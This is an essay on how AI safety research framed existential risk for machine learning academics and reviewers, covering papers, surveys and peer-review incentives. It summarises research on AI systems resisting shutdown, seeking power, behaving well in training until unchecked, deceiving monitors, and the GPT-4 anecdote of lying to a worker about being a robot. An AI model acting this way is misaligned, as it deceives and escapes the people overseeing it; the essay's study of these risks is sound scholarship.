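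Superintelligence comes up at the very end of the long-term control section, mostly in quotations. Russell and colleagues quote an AAAI panel that reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, in which machines rapidly improve themselves, but still wanted more research. They also quote a passage from a Stanford study on whether people could lose control of superintelligences that "would threaten humanity". The word "extinction" does not appear in the article.

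The argument for doing the long-term research also requires only a non-negligible chance of building human-level AI, just as a modest chance of fire is enough to justify home insurance. To show that experts can be wrong about such chances, Russell and colleagues recall that Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard conceived of the chain reaction.

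In his 2015 email to the Montreal mailing list, Krueger wrote that the document failed to convey a proper sense of urgency, and that this was "probably a deliberate move to gain wider support". Because a popular article circulating on the list had left out the document's "darker" passages, he pointed his colleagues to them and quoted the one about systems that would avoid being switched off.

The email is useful because Krueger wrote it before anyone was arguing over the history, but it records a guess by a master's student who had not helped write the document. Compromise could also explain the mild tone. Dozens of people contributed, including Thomas Dietterich, who later complained about the "AI-doomer" perspective of a survey, and a text that so many people can support is usually milder than what its most worried contributor would have written alone. The authors were also open about their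 backgrounds, and the article gives Daniel Dewey's job title as research fellow on machine superintelligence. The mild wording didn't satisfy everyone, since the authors had to deny in their conclusion that the agenda was "anti-AI".

### *Concrete Problems* and the vase

Researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems* in 2016. Amodei and colleagues define their subject as accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. In the introduction, they mention superintelligence as an example of the extreme scenarios they consider unnecessary. In a paragraph on related work near the end, they credit a "Futurist Community", including MIRI and Bostrom's institute, with studying very advanced AI at "a more philosophical level". In the conclusion, they describe small accidents as a very concrete threat and say that the risk of larger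 ones is "more difficult to gauge".

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" still covers loss of human control, but through small-scale examples. Two of its five problems concern wrong objectives. A robot told to move a box may knock over a vase because its objective gives no weight to the vase. Bostrom's story of the paperclip machine has the same fault, an objective that covers one part of the world and ignores the rest. The other three problems are how to supervise a system when checking its work takes a lot of time or effort, how to let it explore without disaster, and how to keep it reliable in unfamiliar surroundings.

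One suggested remedy for side effects is to penalise an agent for gaining influence, as when a cleaning robot brings a bucket of water into a room full of electronics. Researchers already had a measure of influence, called empowerment:

max I(A; S)

Here A is the agent's possible actions, S is the situation that could follow, and I is mutual information, the number of bits that one reveals about the other. An agent locked in a room has low empowerment, and one with the key has more. Amodei and colleagues then explain why simply penalising this number would not work. A button that cuts the power to a million homes can only be pressed or not pressed, so it counts as a single bit. An agent might also break the vase on purpose, to remove its option of breaking it later.

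This is research on power-seeking AI without the name, and it supports the view that the engineering version was better science. A student can test a penalty on influence in a simulated room and see how it fails, whereas nobody can experiment on a future superintelligence. A general warning about powerful machines also could not have shown why the obvious measure fails.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* looks for problems that are "ready for experimentation today" and describes work on them as "robustly useful" against both short-term and long-term risks. It cites two published critics of Bostrom, Ernest Davis and Neil Lawrence, for the point that talk of extreme scenarios lacks precision. Chris Olah announced the paper on Google's research blog under the title *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*.

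Two of the paper's six authors had already written informally about AI safety, though, and the paper credits those posts, including Christiano's blog on AI control, as an inspiration. A Future of Life Institute grant supported Christiano. The acknowledgements include Krueger, who gave detailed feedback, and Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk. Some of the authors probably had superintelligence in mind and also sincerely thought cleaning robots were the better way to study it. We can't tell from the text which consideration mattered more to them, and the six may not have agreed.

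### "Existential safety" in 2020

The first long technical agenda to put existential risk up front came four years later. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, use "existential" in the title and the abstract, and discuss human extinction from the first page of the introduction. They write in the preface that they knew of no technical agenda that discussed existential risk from AI explicitly and at length, and suggest four reasons:

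1. The problem involves so many people, present and future, that no single researcher can easily take it on.
2. Computer scientists were not in the habit of writing about the harm their work could do.
3. Most of the relevant research also helps with smaller problems, and authors explain it through those because they are more concrete.
4. The idea first became popular through science fiction, and sensational press coverage put some academics off.

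Only the fourth reason concerns respectability. According to the third, reframing happens almost automatically, because a writer who wants to be understood picks the most familiar example. Critch and Krueger call this overlap with present-day problems "a feature, not a bug", since it gives people with different worries a reason to work together.

They chose extinction over global catastrophe in general, arguing that it is more concrete and that nearly everyone agrees it would be bad. *Concrete Problems*, by contrast, had treated extinction as the speculative topic and the robot as the concrete one. Both views are reasonable, because extinction is a precise outcome but any particular route to it is speculative.

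Critch and Krueger also separate safety from existential safety, the narrower term for work aimed at existential risk. They say that the AI systems of 2020 were too limited to threaten humanity's existence. A method that makes today's driverless cars safer might also work on far more powerful systems, or it might fail on them after creating a false sense of security. Which methods will carry over is therefore a research question, and using "safety" for both cars and superintelligence hides it. Krueger now says that people popularised "existential safety" to resist this dilution of the word "safety".

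The central technical idea is "prepotent" AI, meaning AI whose deployment would transform the world at least as much as humanity has, in a way that humanity could not stop. Such AI doesn't have to be as intelligent as a person. Critch and Krueger then discuss 29 research directions, many of them respectable subjects such as explaining a model's decisions, reporting its confidence accurately and learning what users prefer. They say that researchers will probably pursue many of these directions for unrelated reasons. So they reframed in the opposite direction, giving ordinary research an existential motive. They say they are writing for people who already have some interest in existential risk, and are not trying to persuade anyone that it is likely.

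### Two papers with the same lead author

The clearest case of reframing is a pair of papers that Dan Hendrycks led within about a year of each other. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) defines its subject as research on making the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". Long-tail risks are those from rare and extreme events. The paper's examples are well-known accidents, such as the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft that killed 346 people, and the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. The main text mentions neither extinction nor existential risk. The closest wording is in the third part of the appendix, where a scale for rating each problem's importance runs from "catastrophes" up to "more plausible permanent catastrophes", which are existential by most definitions.

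By contrast, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, name existential risk in the title, the abstract and the introduction. They also list research problems, and most of these match the earlier ones. The reasons they give for working on them are different:

| Problem | Reason given in 2021 | Reason given in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting deliberate attacks | Attackers can slip malware or copied images past a detector | A powerful AI could exploit errors in another AI's model of human values |
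| Detecting anomalies | Operators of hazardous systems need warnings, and misuse often looks new | A "watchdog" could catch rogue AI early |
| Finding hidden behaviour | A particular piece of jewellery could fool a face-recognition lock | Hidden triggers are a small-scale model of an AI that turns on people later |
| Honesty | Models give fluent explanations that they have made up | A deceptive AI could conceal its plans until nobody can stop it |
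| Power-seeking | One of several unintended goals, mentioned in a single sentence | A heading of its own, because such systems "could permanently disempower humanity" |

Beyond what the 2021 column shows, Hendrycks and colleagues say that advanced systems might learn to deceive the people who monitor them, and compare this to digital organisms that evolved to "play dead" while under observation. They also say that one AI could exploit flaws in another's objective. Most of the steps in the argument for existential risk are in the paper, but they are scattered across sections, and Hendrycks and colleagues never put them together into a conclusion.

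Hendrycks and Mazeika come close to acknowledging the reframing. They write that "much research on AI safety is motivated by reducing x-risk" and cite *Unsolved Problems*, which describes the research but doesn't mention that motive.

They also changed how they judge whether a problem is neglected. In 2021 the test was how many papers on it appeared at leading conferences. In 2022 they added several signs of likely neglect, including that people do not think the problem "respectable or serious". Stigma then becomes a reason to work on a topic, because a researcher who ignores the stigma will face less competition.

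Hendrycks presumably did not become worried about extinction between the two papers. He wrote the first for academics he thought unreceptive to the subject. The second is a guide for people who want to analyse existential risk, so it could hardly avoid the term. The author lists also differ. *Unsolved Problems* had four authors, including Carlini, who had been a sceptic at the time of GPT-2, and co-authors may leave out what they do not all believe. Still, the papers show that a lead author can drop extinction from one paper and restore it soon afterwards with very little change in the research problems, and that the wording of the 2021 paper was a poor guide to Hendrycks's level of concern.

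Even the open version is cautious. Hendrycks and Mazeika say that "some" people speculate about existential risk, that many consider it a low-probability risk, and that some estimates for the next century are in single digits. Much of their vocabulary comes from engineers who run chemical plants and aircraft. They measure reliability in "nines", for instance, with the formula

k = −log₁₀(1 − p)

where p is the probability that nothing goes wrong. At 99% a system has two nines, and at 99.9% it has three. Suppose that p is the chance of getting through a year without an existential catastrophe, and that it stays the same every year. Two nines would then give civilisation about 100 more years on average, and three nines about 1,000. For most products there is some level of reliability that is good enough, but Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that this does not hold for a failure that can happen only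 once.

### Existential motives added afterwards

Hendrycks and Mazeika also offer an "x-risk sheet", a questionnaire on which researchers explain how a paper might reduce existential risk. For one question, researchers describe a future scenario in which the work could prevent a sudden, large-scale loss of life. Hendrycks and Mazeika fill in sheets for five existing papers. One, a well-known 2018 paper on adversarial training, showed how to make image classifiers resist small malicious changes to a picture. They recast it as a step towards objectives that a powerful AI could not game, though they admit that the paper's way of measuring image changes may turn out to be irrelevant to that purpose.

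Another of the five, *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, showed that a detector gets better at spotting unfamiliar inputs if it trains on a varied set of odd examples. Hendrycks and Mazeika, two of its three authors, wrote in its sheet that the method could help detect colluding AIs and weapons that are power-seeking AI systems. The third author was Dietterich, the critic of "doomer" surveys. There is no single answer to whether the paper was existential-risk research in disguise, because the three would probably disagree.

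The sheets also show how easily someone can supply an existential motive for a paper after it is written. If a paper on image classifiers can be given one, so can much of robustness research, most of it by people who never thought about extinction. A paper whose topic fits the existential-risk agenda is therefore weak evidence that its author was worried about that risk. Statements outside the paper, like Hendrycks's about his readers, are much stronger evidence.

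### From "inner alignment failure" to "goal misgeneralization"

One idea changed its name twice in about three years. In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues, in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, described a danger that remains even if designers choose exactly the right objective. Training might produce a model that itself searches for ways to achieve some goal, and this goal might only resemble the one the designers trained it on. They used the term "inner alignment" for the problem of making the two goals match. In the worst case, the model understands that it is in training and behaves well until it no longer has to.

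In 2021, Jack Koch, Lauro Langosco and colleagues produced simple examples of a related failure, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. In the best-known example, they trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

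People who followed the alignment forums tended to call this an inner alignment failure. The researchers preferred "objective robustness", and they discussed the terminology at length in a separate post. Under the strict 2019 definition, inner alignment concerns a model that carries out its own search, and researchers cannot tell whether a network does that by watching a character run past a coin. "Objective robustness" describes only the behaviour, so the experiment could support it. The term also distinguished this failure from those that robustness researchers usually studied, in which a model becomes incompetent in unfamiliar surroundings.

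The work appeared at ICML in 2022 as *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, with Krueger among the authors. How well a model generalises from its training to new cases is one of the oldest questions in machine learning, so reviewers could see at once from the new name where the paper belonged. The new name also describes the fault itself, whereas the earlier term, "objective robustness", described the quality that was missing. The paper explains why the fault matters without describing a takeover. It argues that an incompetent agent can cause accidents, but an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can use its abilities to bring about much worse outcomes.

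The renaming did lose something, since a reader who meets only "goal misgeneralization" may never hear about a model that behaves well in training on purpose. But CoinRun provided no evidence of such a model, so the first change of name corrected an overstatement, whatever its effect on the paper's reception. The second change looks more like a choice made for an audience. Hendrycks and colleagues had meanwhile described the same failure in *Unsolved Problems* as "competent errors", with the example of a digital assistant that can book a flight with a credit card but picks the wrong destination.

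### What machine learning researchers liked to read

Vael Gates and Collin Burns, a machine learning researcher, tried in 2022 to find out which presentations of the problem worked. For *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* they recruited 28 people who had published at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR in 2021, and gave them short readings and talks about AI safety. The participants rated each one on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. Combining the three ratings produced this order, from best to worst:

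1. Jacob Steinhardt, *More Is Different for AI*
2. Vael Gates, *Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI*
3. Sam Bowman, *Why I Think More NLP Researchers Should Engage with AI Safety Concerns*
4. John Schulman, *Frequent Arguments About Alignment*
5. Stuart Russell, *Of Myths and Moonshine*
6. Paul Christiano, *Current Work in AI Alignment*
7. Ajeya Cotra, *Why Alignment Could Be Hard with Modern Deep Learning*
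8. Joe Carlsmith, *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*

Steinhardt, a machine learning professor who co-wrote both *Concrete Problems* and *Unsolved Problems*, argues that systems often change qualitatively as they grow, so future models will surprise people who extrapolate from present ones. Carlsmith, a philosopher, argues step by step that power-seeking AI systems could permanently disempower humanity. Gates and Burns concluded that researchers prefer technical material written by other machine learning researchers, and noted that the three lowest-rated items were popular among people who already worried about AI risk.

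The best-liked texts barely mention existential risk, so this is weaker evidence for reframing than it seems. Someone could like Steinhardt's posts, agree with everything in them and still think extinction far-fetched. People also agree more readily with modest claims than with ambitious ones. Carlsmith's argument has six premises, and a reader who gave each of them an 80% chance, given the ones before it, would give the conclusion only about a 26% chance. Low agreement with Carlsmith may partly reflect how much he asked readers to accept.

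The study was a small pilot, and its readings differed in length, format, technical detail and the author's standing in the field, among other things, so it can't separate the effect of naming extinction from the effect of a philosopher addressing engineers. Gates also wrote one of the readings. A better test would give two randomly chosen groups the same text, with and without a paragraph on extinction, and ask both groups to estimate the probability of the risk before and after reading. That would show whether the milder version persuades more people of the risk or is just more pleasant to read.

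### A hundred conversations

During his master's and doctoral studies in machine learning, Marius Hobbhahn discussed AI safety with between 100 and 200 academics, from undergraduates to professors, in settings that ranged from short chats to invited talks. He reported in *Lessons Learned from Talking to >100 Academics About AI Safety* (2022) that most were more open than he had expected. They accepted that there was a problem and asked questions about it, and some pointed him to research on interpretability and robustness that he hadn't known about.

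People were less likely to take Hobbhahn seriously when he began with existential risk, and most of them strongly disliked an alarmist tone. They were more interested when he began with the difficulty of controlling or understanding a model. Explaining the problem also worked better than trying to convert people. Detailed arguments about how deep learning could go badly wrong still usually worked well, including those of Cotra, whose article came second to last in Gates and Burns's ranking. These arguments may have done better in conversation because Hobbhahn could answer objections as they came up, or because people are politer to a speaker than to a text.

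Many of Hobbhahn's listeners kept views that make extinction seem unlikely. They worried more about people misusing AI, for surveillance for example, than about a system acting against everyone's wishes, and they had a very strong intuition that AI is a tool that does what it is told. Some thought that AI safety meant fairness, medical AI or self-driving cars. Senior academics tended to dismiss the problem faster, although Hobbhahn had spoken to only a handful of professors.

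These are one person's impressions of conversations he led. He kept no comparison group, his pitch improved with practice, and by the later conversations, language models were already making the subject more plausible. His findings agree with those of Gates and Burns on one point, that researchers listen more readily when the risk is framed technically. Neither source shows that the people who listened came to think catastrophe more likely.

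Many researchers asked Hobbhahn how they could contribute, but they were often more interested in making their existing topic sound like AI safety than in changing it. By 2022, some were thus ready to do the reverse of what people worried about extinction had done for years, which was to present their work as ordinary machine learning. Hobbhahn thought this was understandable for doctoral students, who knew that safety was not yet an established academic field and that they might struggle to publish in it.

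## What do peer reviewers reward and penalise in papers about catastrophic risk?

The doctoral students Hobbhahn met had reason to worry about publishing. Conference reviewers apply much the same standards to every subject, and those standards suit experiments on existing models better than arguments about future ones. A paper about catastrophic risk can therefore do badly even with reviewers who don't object to the topic.

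### What reviewers want from any paper

Machine learning researchers make much of their progress by competing on shared tests. Someone publishes a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with a rule for scoring the answers, and other groups try to beat the best score. In image recognition the most important benchmark was ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Researchers used it because methods that worked well on ImageNet usually worked well elsewhere too, though few of them cared about telling cats from dogs.

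A conventional paper names a measurable problem, proposes a method and shows that the method scores better than earlier ones. Good papers also include ablations, which remove parts of the method one at a time to find out which part produced the gain. Researchers prefer scores that a computer can calculate, because human raters are slow, expensive and inconsistent. This puts unmeasured problems at a disadvantage, because reviewers can't tell whether a new paper has made any progress on a problem that nobody can score.

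Safety researchers usually get round this by studying a small version of the large problem, as with the vase or CoinRun. Critics of existential-risk arguments doubt that a game character running past a coin has much in common with a superhuman system pursuing the wrong goal. Reviewers can accept the experiment and ignore that comparison, so an author who wants the paper accepted has little reason to insist on it.

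In principle, reviewers also expect authors to claim no more than their evidence supports. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, suspected that machine learning research was getting worse at this. Most of their examples come from well-known work on ordinary machine learning rather than safety, and several come from their own work.

One example is batch normalization, a popular technique for training neural networks. Its inventors said it worked by reducing "internal covariate shift", but never said how to measure this. Later authors repeated the explanation as fact, although some research suggests it is wrong. Lipton and Steinhardt contrast this with the paper that introduced dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training. That paper speculates at length about a parallel with sexual reproduction, but does so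 in a section headed "Motivation", which makes clear that the parallel is not a finding.

Lipton and Steinhardt also object to names that imply more than the authors have shown, such as "curiosity" and "fear" for training techniques, and to "suitcase words" that combine several meanings. One of their targets is an equation in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* that assumes "intelligence" and "optimization power" can each be measured by a single number. So Steinhardt, a co-author of *Concrete Problems*, was willing to hold the best-known book on AI risk to the field's usual standards.

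### Where the forecast goes

Suppose a researcher trains an agent in a simulated building and finds that it blocks its own off switch in 30 of 100 trials. The paper could report this and add that more capable successors might do the same when nobody can stop them. A reviewer can check the reported result against the data, but the claim about successors clearly goes beyond the experiment. It is about systems that do not exist, so there is no score to report and no earlier method to beat.

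The author could treat the second claim as a hypothesis and look for another experiment that bears on it, but this is slow. It is quicker to move the claim to a closing paragraph or a section on motivation, as the dropout paper does with its speculation. In 2020 NeurIPS also began to require a statement on societal consequences, which gave authors another place for it. Cutting the claim is quickest, and it frees space in a paper that may have only about nine pages for its main text.

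Cutting can make sense even if very few reviewers are hostile. Suppose one reviewer in five marks a paper down for mentioning extinction, and the other four don't mind. A paper with three reviewers then has a chance of

1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49

of getting at least one who objects. With so many rejections, a single low score can do a lot of damage, while a sentence about extinction will rarely earn a paper any extra points. Authors might therefore all drop such sentences even though 80% of reviewers would have let them stand. This would look the same from outside as a field in which nearly everyone was hostile.

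Overwork probably makes reviewers less flexible. Lipton and Steinhardt suspect that overworked, experienced reviewers fall back on a mental checklist and reward formulaic papers over more ambitious ones that don't fit the template. They also concede that high standards can keep original ideas from being published, since original ideas are more likely to be speculative. If an author can share an idea only by breaking the standards Lipton and Steinhardt recommend, they would rather the author share it.

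### "Too speculative"

A paper by Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, and two academic co-authors shows how authors adapt an argument about future systems to a conference. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, start from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training language models. People rate a model's outputs, and training makes the model more likely to produce outputs of the kind they rate highly. The argument then has four steps:

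1. Raters make mistakes, so training also rewards outputs that merely look good. In one experiment, a program that was supposed to grab a ball put its claw between the ball and the camera, so that it appeared to be holding it.
2. A model that knows enough about its own situation, such as what its raters check, can exploit their mistakes only where they won't notice.
3. Training may also give the model goals that apply far beyond the tasks it practised on and that differ from what its designers wanted.
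4. Power is useful for most such goals, and so is behaving well until training is over.

Before ICLR accepted the paper, a chair rejected it as "too speculative" even though the reviewers liked it, according to *Alignment, Goals, and The Gut-Head Gap*, a long blog review of the paper. The blogger is repeating what someone else said and doesn't name the venue, but the remark fits the norms of peer review, since the paper has no new method or benchmark and is mostly about systems that nobody has built.

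Ngo and colleagues seem to have expected this objection when they wrote the ICLR version. In a section defending "pre-formal conjectures", they say that caution is warranted about things nobody has cleanly observed, but that waiting for clean observations could mean waiting until the risks are severe. In a note to readers of the "reviewed manuscript", they say that they offer conceptual analysis and not new experiments. They explain and justify many of their claims in long endnotes, and their account of how AI systems might gain control of "key levers of power" is in the third appendix.

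Ngo and colleagues report two small tests. GPT-4 correctly answered 85% of a set of questions about its own design and training. It also classified every news article correctly when asked whether the text could have been in its training data. A model would need some ability of this kind to behave differently after training, but the researchers say they tested only whether GPT-4 could detect the difference. These tests are the most conventional part of the paper, and they support only a small part of its argument.

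The ICLR abstract is also milder than an earlier one. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) first posted the paper as a preprint, and its September 2023 abstract argued that AGIs could learn to pursue goals in conflict with human interests "without substantial effort to prevent it". The ICLR version drops that phrase, calls the work a position paper and says it examines "the technical difficulty" of aligning "hypothetical AGI systems". The argument that follows is nearly the same in both.

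The authors have not publicly explained the change. A reviewer may have asked for it, or they may have made it in anticipation of review. Their 2025 revision of the preprint restored the blunter phrase, and its abstract says that misaligned AGIs might "irreversibly undermine human control over the world". They had more evidence by then and say so, but that doesn't explain why the phrase was already there in 2023 and missing from the ICLR version. The change looks like an adjustment for the venue, since the authors had evidently not become less worried.

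Despite its milder wording, the ICLR paper calls deploying power-seeking AGIs "an unacceptable risk", and the reviewers accepted this strong conclusion. The paper surrounds it with citations, and the main text avoids the field's two most awkward words, "extinction" and "existential". It mentions a threat to human civilisation only when describing what earlier writers argued.

Reviewers who call a paper "too speculative" can also be pointing to a real gap in its argument. The blogger thought the paper deserved publication but was not persuaded by the third step. Someone who wants to be a good father wants some money, but not unlimited money, and an AI that wants Walmart to be profitable might be similar. To show that such an AI would disempower humanity, Ngo and colleagues would need to explain why it would be so much greedier than most people.

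The blogger wanted more explicit theory and a detailed, year-by-year story of how things might go wrong, and tried writing one. The blogger admitted that an editorial board that disliked the original paper would probably not have liked the story either. The scenario that might persuade a doubtful reader is also the material a conference reviewer is most likely to object to, and it tends to end up in an appendix that reviewers don't have to read.

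### A theorem about power

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021), published at NeurIPS, presents the fourth step in a more conventional way by turning part of it into mathematics. Its abstract begins by reporting that "some researchers speculate" that intelligent agents would seek power, while others reply that such agents need not have human-like instincts. The paper presents the alarming idea as other people's speculation, then contributes a formal theory, with proofs, to clarify the discussion.

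They work with Markov decision processes, which are simplified worlds made up of states, actions that move an agent between states, and a reward for being in each state. A policy is a rule that tells the agent what to do in each state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state *s* roughly as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions *R*:

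POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the highest total reward the agent can expect when it starts at *s*. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent gets that reward whatever it does next. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and the fraction in front turns a total over time into an average per step.

A small example shows why optimal agents tend to avoid being switched off. Suppose an agent's reward depends on the final state it reaches. If it allows a shutdown, it reaches one final state, and if it stays on, it can choose among three others. If the rewards of all four states are drawn at random from the same distribution, each state is equally likely to be the best, so staying on is optimal for three out of four reward functions. If staying on gives the agent 99 final states to choose from, the share rises to 99%. The argument doesn't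 require an instinct for survival, so it answers the objection that the abstract mentions.

Safety researchers had lacked a reference that sceptical colleagues would respect until Turner et al. published "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power". Some of them sent the paper to reinforcement learning researchers for this reason. Others thought this was risky, because people who read only the title might believe that the paper had proved a central argument for existential risk. Turner et al. state in the conclusion that it does not. The theorems concern optimal policies, and trained systems are rarely optimal.

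Turner later became one of the harshest critics of this line of work. In May 2023 he added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a companion forum post, calling it "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". His main objection was that it gave an unrealistic picture of what rewards do in training. He argued that rewards shape how a system tends to behave, but that getting reward need not become the system's goal.

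Reviewers are well placed to check whether a proof follows from its assumptions. In this case the proofs seem to be fine, but no one can tell from the mathematics whether real systems resemble the assumptions. Lipton remembers an experienced colleague telling him, early in his doctorate, that a paper needed more equations because they tend to convince reviewers of technical depth. A speculative claim may therefore get through review more easily with a theorem attached, without being much better supported as a forecast.

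Turner and Prasad Tadepalli dropped the assumption that agents act optimally in a follow-up at NeurIPS 2022. They open the abstract by saying that if capable agents generally have an incentive to seek power, they will pose "enormous risks" as well as benefits. So reviewers at a leading conference did not insist that authors hide this motive, at least when they followed it with proofs.

### How much of a decision is chance

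Conference decisions are very noisy, so individual cases like these are weak evidence of what reviewers reward or penalise. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS sent a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. One committee rejected 57% of the papers that the other accepted. If the committees had chosen papers at random, the figure would have been about 77.5%.

NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021, again with about a tenth of its submissions, by then a much larger number. The two committees disagreed about 23% of these papers, and the organisers estimated that about half the list of accepted papers would change if they ran the process again. The second figure is higher because it covers only accepted papers, and both committees reject most papers. If each committee accepts 24 of the same 100 papers, and 12 are on both lists, they disagree about 24 of the 100, but half of each list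 is different.

It is common for one venue to reject a paper and another to accept it, as apparently happened with Ngo's. Different reviewers might have accepted the blunter abstract or rejected the milder one. Measuring a penalty for talk of catastrophe would require sending reviewers many pairs of papers that differ only in that respect, and even then variation among reviewers would hide a small effect.

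The publicly available reviews are also a biased sample. ICLR and NeurIPS both run their reviewing on the website OpenReview. ICLR publishes reviews of rejected papers as well as accepted ones, but NeurIPS normally publishes reviews of rejected papers only with the authors' permission. Reviews from either conference also can't show how reviewers would have responded to passages that authors deleted before submitting.

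Reviews from ICLR 2026 need particular care. ICLR reported that in November 2025 people used a bug in OpenReview to collect and circulate the names of authors and reviewers for more than ten thousand papers, 45% of the conference's total. Some reviewers then received threats or offers of bribes. Reviewers who know their names could leak may also be less frank about a prominent author's speculation, or about their own sympathy for it.

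Acceptance also does not show that a result is right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, published at ICLR in 2025, had the experiments on current models and the measurable effect that reviewers of safety papers usually ask for. It reported that training on human feedback can make a model better at misleading the people who rate it, without anyone intending this. For *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found major bugs that made the training setup unrealistic and easy to exploit. When they fixed the bugs for one experiment, the evidence for the effect disappeared. Conference reviewers rarely have time to check code this closely.

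### Claims that are too small, and evidence that is too weak

Researchers can follow a rule against overclaiming and still understate their results. Samuel Bowman, whose essay for language researchers did well in Gates and Burns's study, argued in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2022) that his field had overreacted to hype and now often played down what its systems could do.

One of Bowman's examples was a 2017 experiment by Robin Jia and Percy Liang. They added a distracting sentence to passages in a reading test, and the average score of 16 systems fell from 75% to 36%. Bowman found that authors were still citing this result years later as evidence about the best current systems, although newer systems performed much better. He saw a similar problem with tests that researchers build from questions a particular model got wrong. A high error rate on such a test is weak evidence of how often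 models fail in ordinary use.

Bowman thought that understating what systems can do damaged researchers' credibility on present harms and left the field less prepared for much more capable systems. This matters for peer review because a false claim that a system can't do something sounds cautious, so reviewers are less likely to ask for evidence. If reviewers question every prediction that models will become dangerous but accept most claims that they are weak, the published literature will understate the risk even when each review is reasonable.

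*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, many of them at Britain's AI Security Institute, calls for stricter standards in safety research. It compares studies of "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water" and "bird". Enthusiasts took this as an invented name for the animal, though Washoe may just have been naming two things in view. Another team studied videos of a chimpanzee called Nim and found that much of his signing copied his teachers'.

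Summerfield and colleagues found the same weaknesses in some research on scheming: reliance on striking anecdotes, too few control conditions, human mental terms applied to machines, and no clear theory of what would count as scheming. Their institute takes the risks of advanced AI seriously, so their criticism is hard to dismiss as coming from people who think the subject is silly. They want better experiments on scheming, and their advice is much like Lipton and Steinhardt's.

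The ICLR paper by Ngo and colleagues describes an early GPT-4 model that reasoned it should not reveal it was a robot, and persuaded a human worker to solve a visual puzzle for it by pretending to have poor eyesight. Ngo and colleagues present this as an early illustration, and acknowledge that some of their examples came from prompts that encouraged models to reason about themselves. To establish what the anecdote shows, a study would have to compare how often models behave this way with and without such encouragement.

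Peer review seems to be more permissive outside machine learning conferences. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil examined 81 peer-reviewed papers about existential risk from AI and found many "bold yet often unsubstantiated claims", including speculative calculations of catastrophe. Someone could publish a forecast of doom, but it was harder to publish one where machine learning researchers would read it.

### Separate tracks for arguments

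In 2018 Lipton and Steinhardt asked machine learning conferences to make room for critical writing, because algorithms and experiments cannot settle whether a problem is worth studying. In 2024 ICML opened a track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting a new method or experiment. Authors must state a position and begin the title with "Position:", and ICML has also asked them to discuss opposing views. Reviewers judge how well the authors support their position and whether the field should discuss it, but they do not have to agree with it. NeurIPS started a similar track in 2025.

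AAAI, which had earlier run a track on safe and robust AI, introduced one on AI alignment for its 2025 conference. Authors there still submit mostly technical work, so they face the usual demands for methods and results, but they no longer have to explain why alignment belongs at the conference.

Because of the ICML track, a paper's title can now assert existential risk. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), including Krueger, published *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* there. They argue that people could lose control of the economy, culture and the state without any sudden takeover, as AI gradually replaces human labour and thought. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, voters and customers, and that need would shrink. The argument concerns whole societies over many years, so it would be very hard to test with a benchmark.

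*Gradual Disempowerment and Systemic AI Risks* (2025) lists the full version of the paper under the quieter title *Gradual Disempowerment: Systemic Existential Risks from Incremental AI Development*. The conference title is blunter, the reverse of what happened to Ngo's abstract. This is most likely because authors in a position track are expected to state a position, such as "humanity faces existential risk".

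This evidence doesn't show what the reviewers believed about extinction, since the rules required them to judge the argument. The separate track may also have a drawback, because a main-track reviewer who dislikes a paragraph about future systems can now politely say that it belongs elsewhere.

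## How do hiring, tenure and grants bear on what academics say about risk?

Academic careers in machine learning depend heavily on conference papers, so a sentence that leads reviewers to reject a paper may also lose its author a job. Hiring and tenure committees could also penalize such statements themselves, because they judge the person as well as the work. No known study isolates this penalty, and the committees meet in private. The evidence consists of testimony, a few successful careers, and public documents from funders, who increasingly pay academics to work on catastrophic risk.

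### From doctoral applicant to tenured professor

Professors decide which doctoral students to admit, based on grades, letters, any earlier research and a statement of the applicant's interests. The likely supervisor usually has the most influence, so an applicant who writes about extinction needs only that professor to like the statement. A statement about robustness would suit more supervisors.

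A student then depends on that supervisor for projects, funding and letters of recommendation. The most direct testimony of discouragement is Krueger's account of this stage. He says that around 2020, students wanted to work on alignment but their professors told them it was a waste of time, and that he had this conversation half a dozen times at every AI conference he went to. He had seen the same thing in the early days of deep learning.

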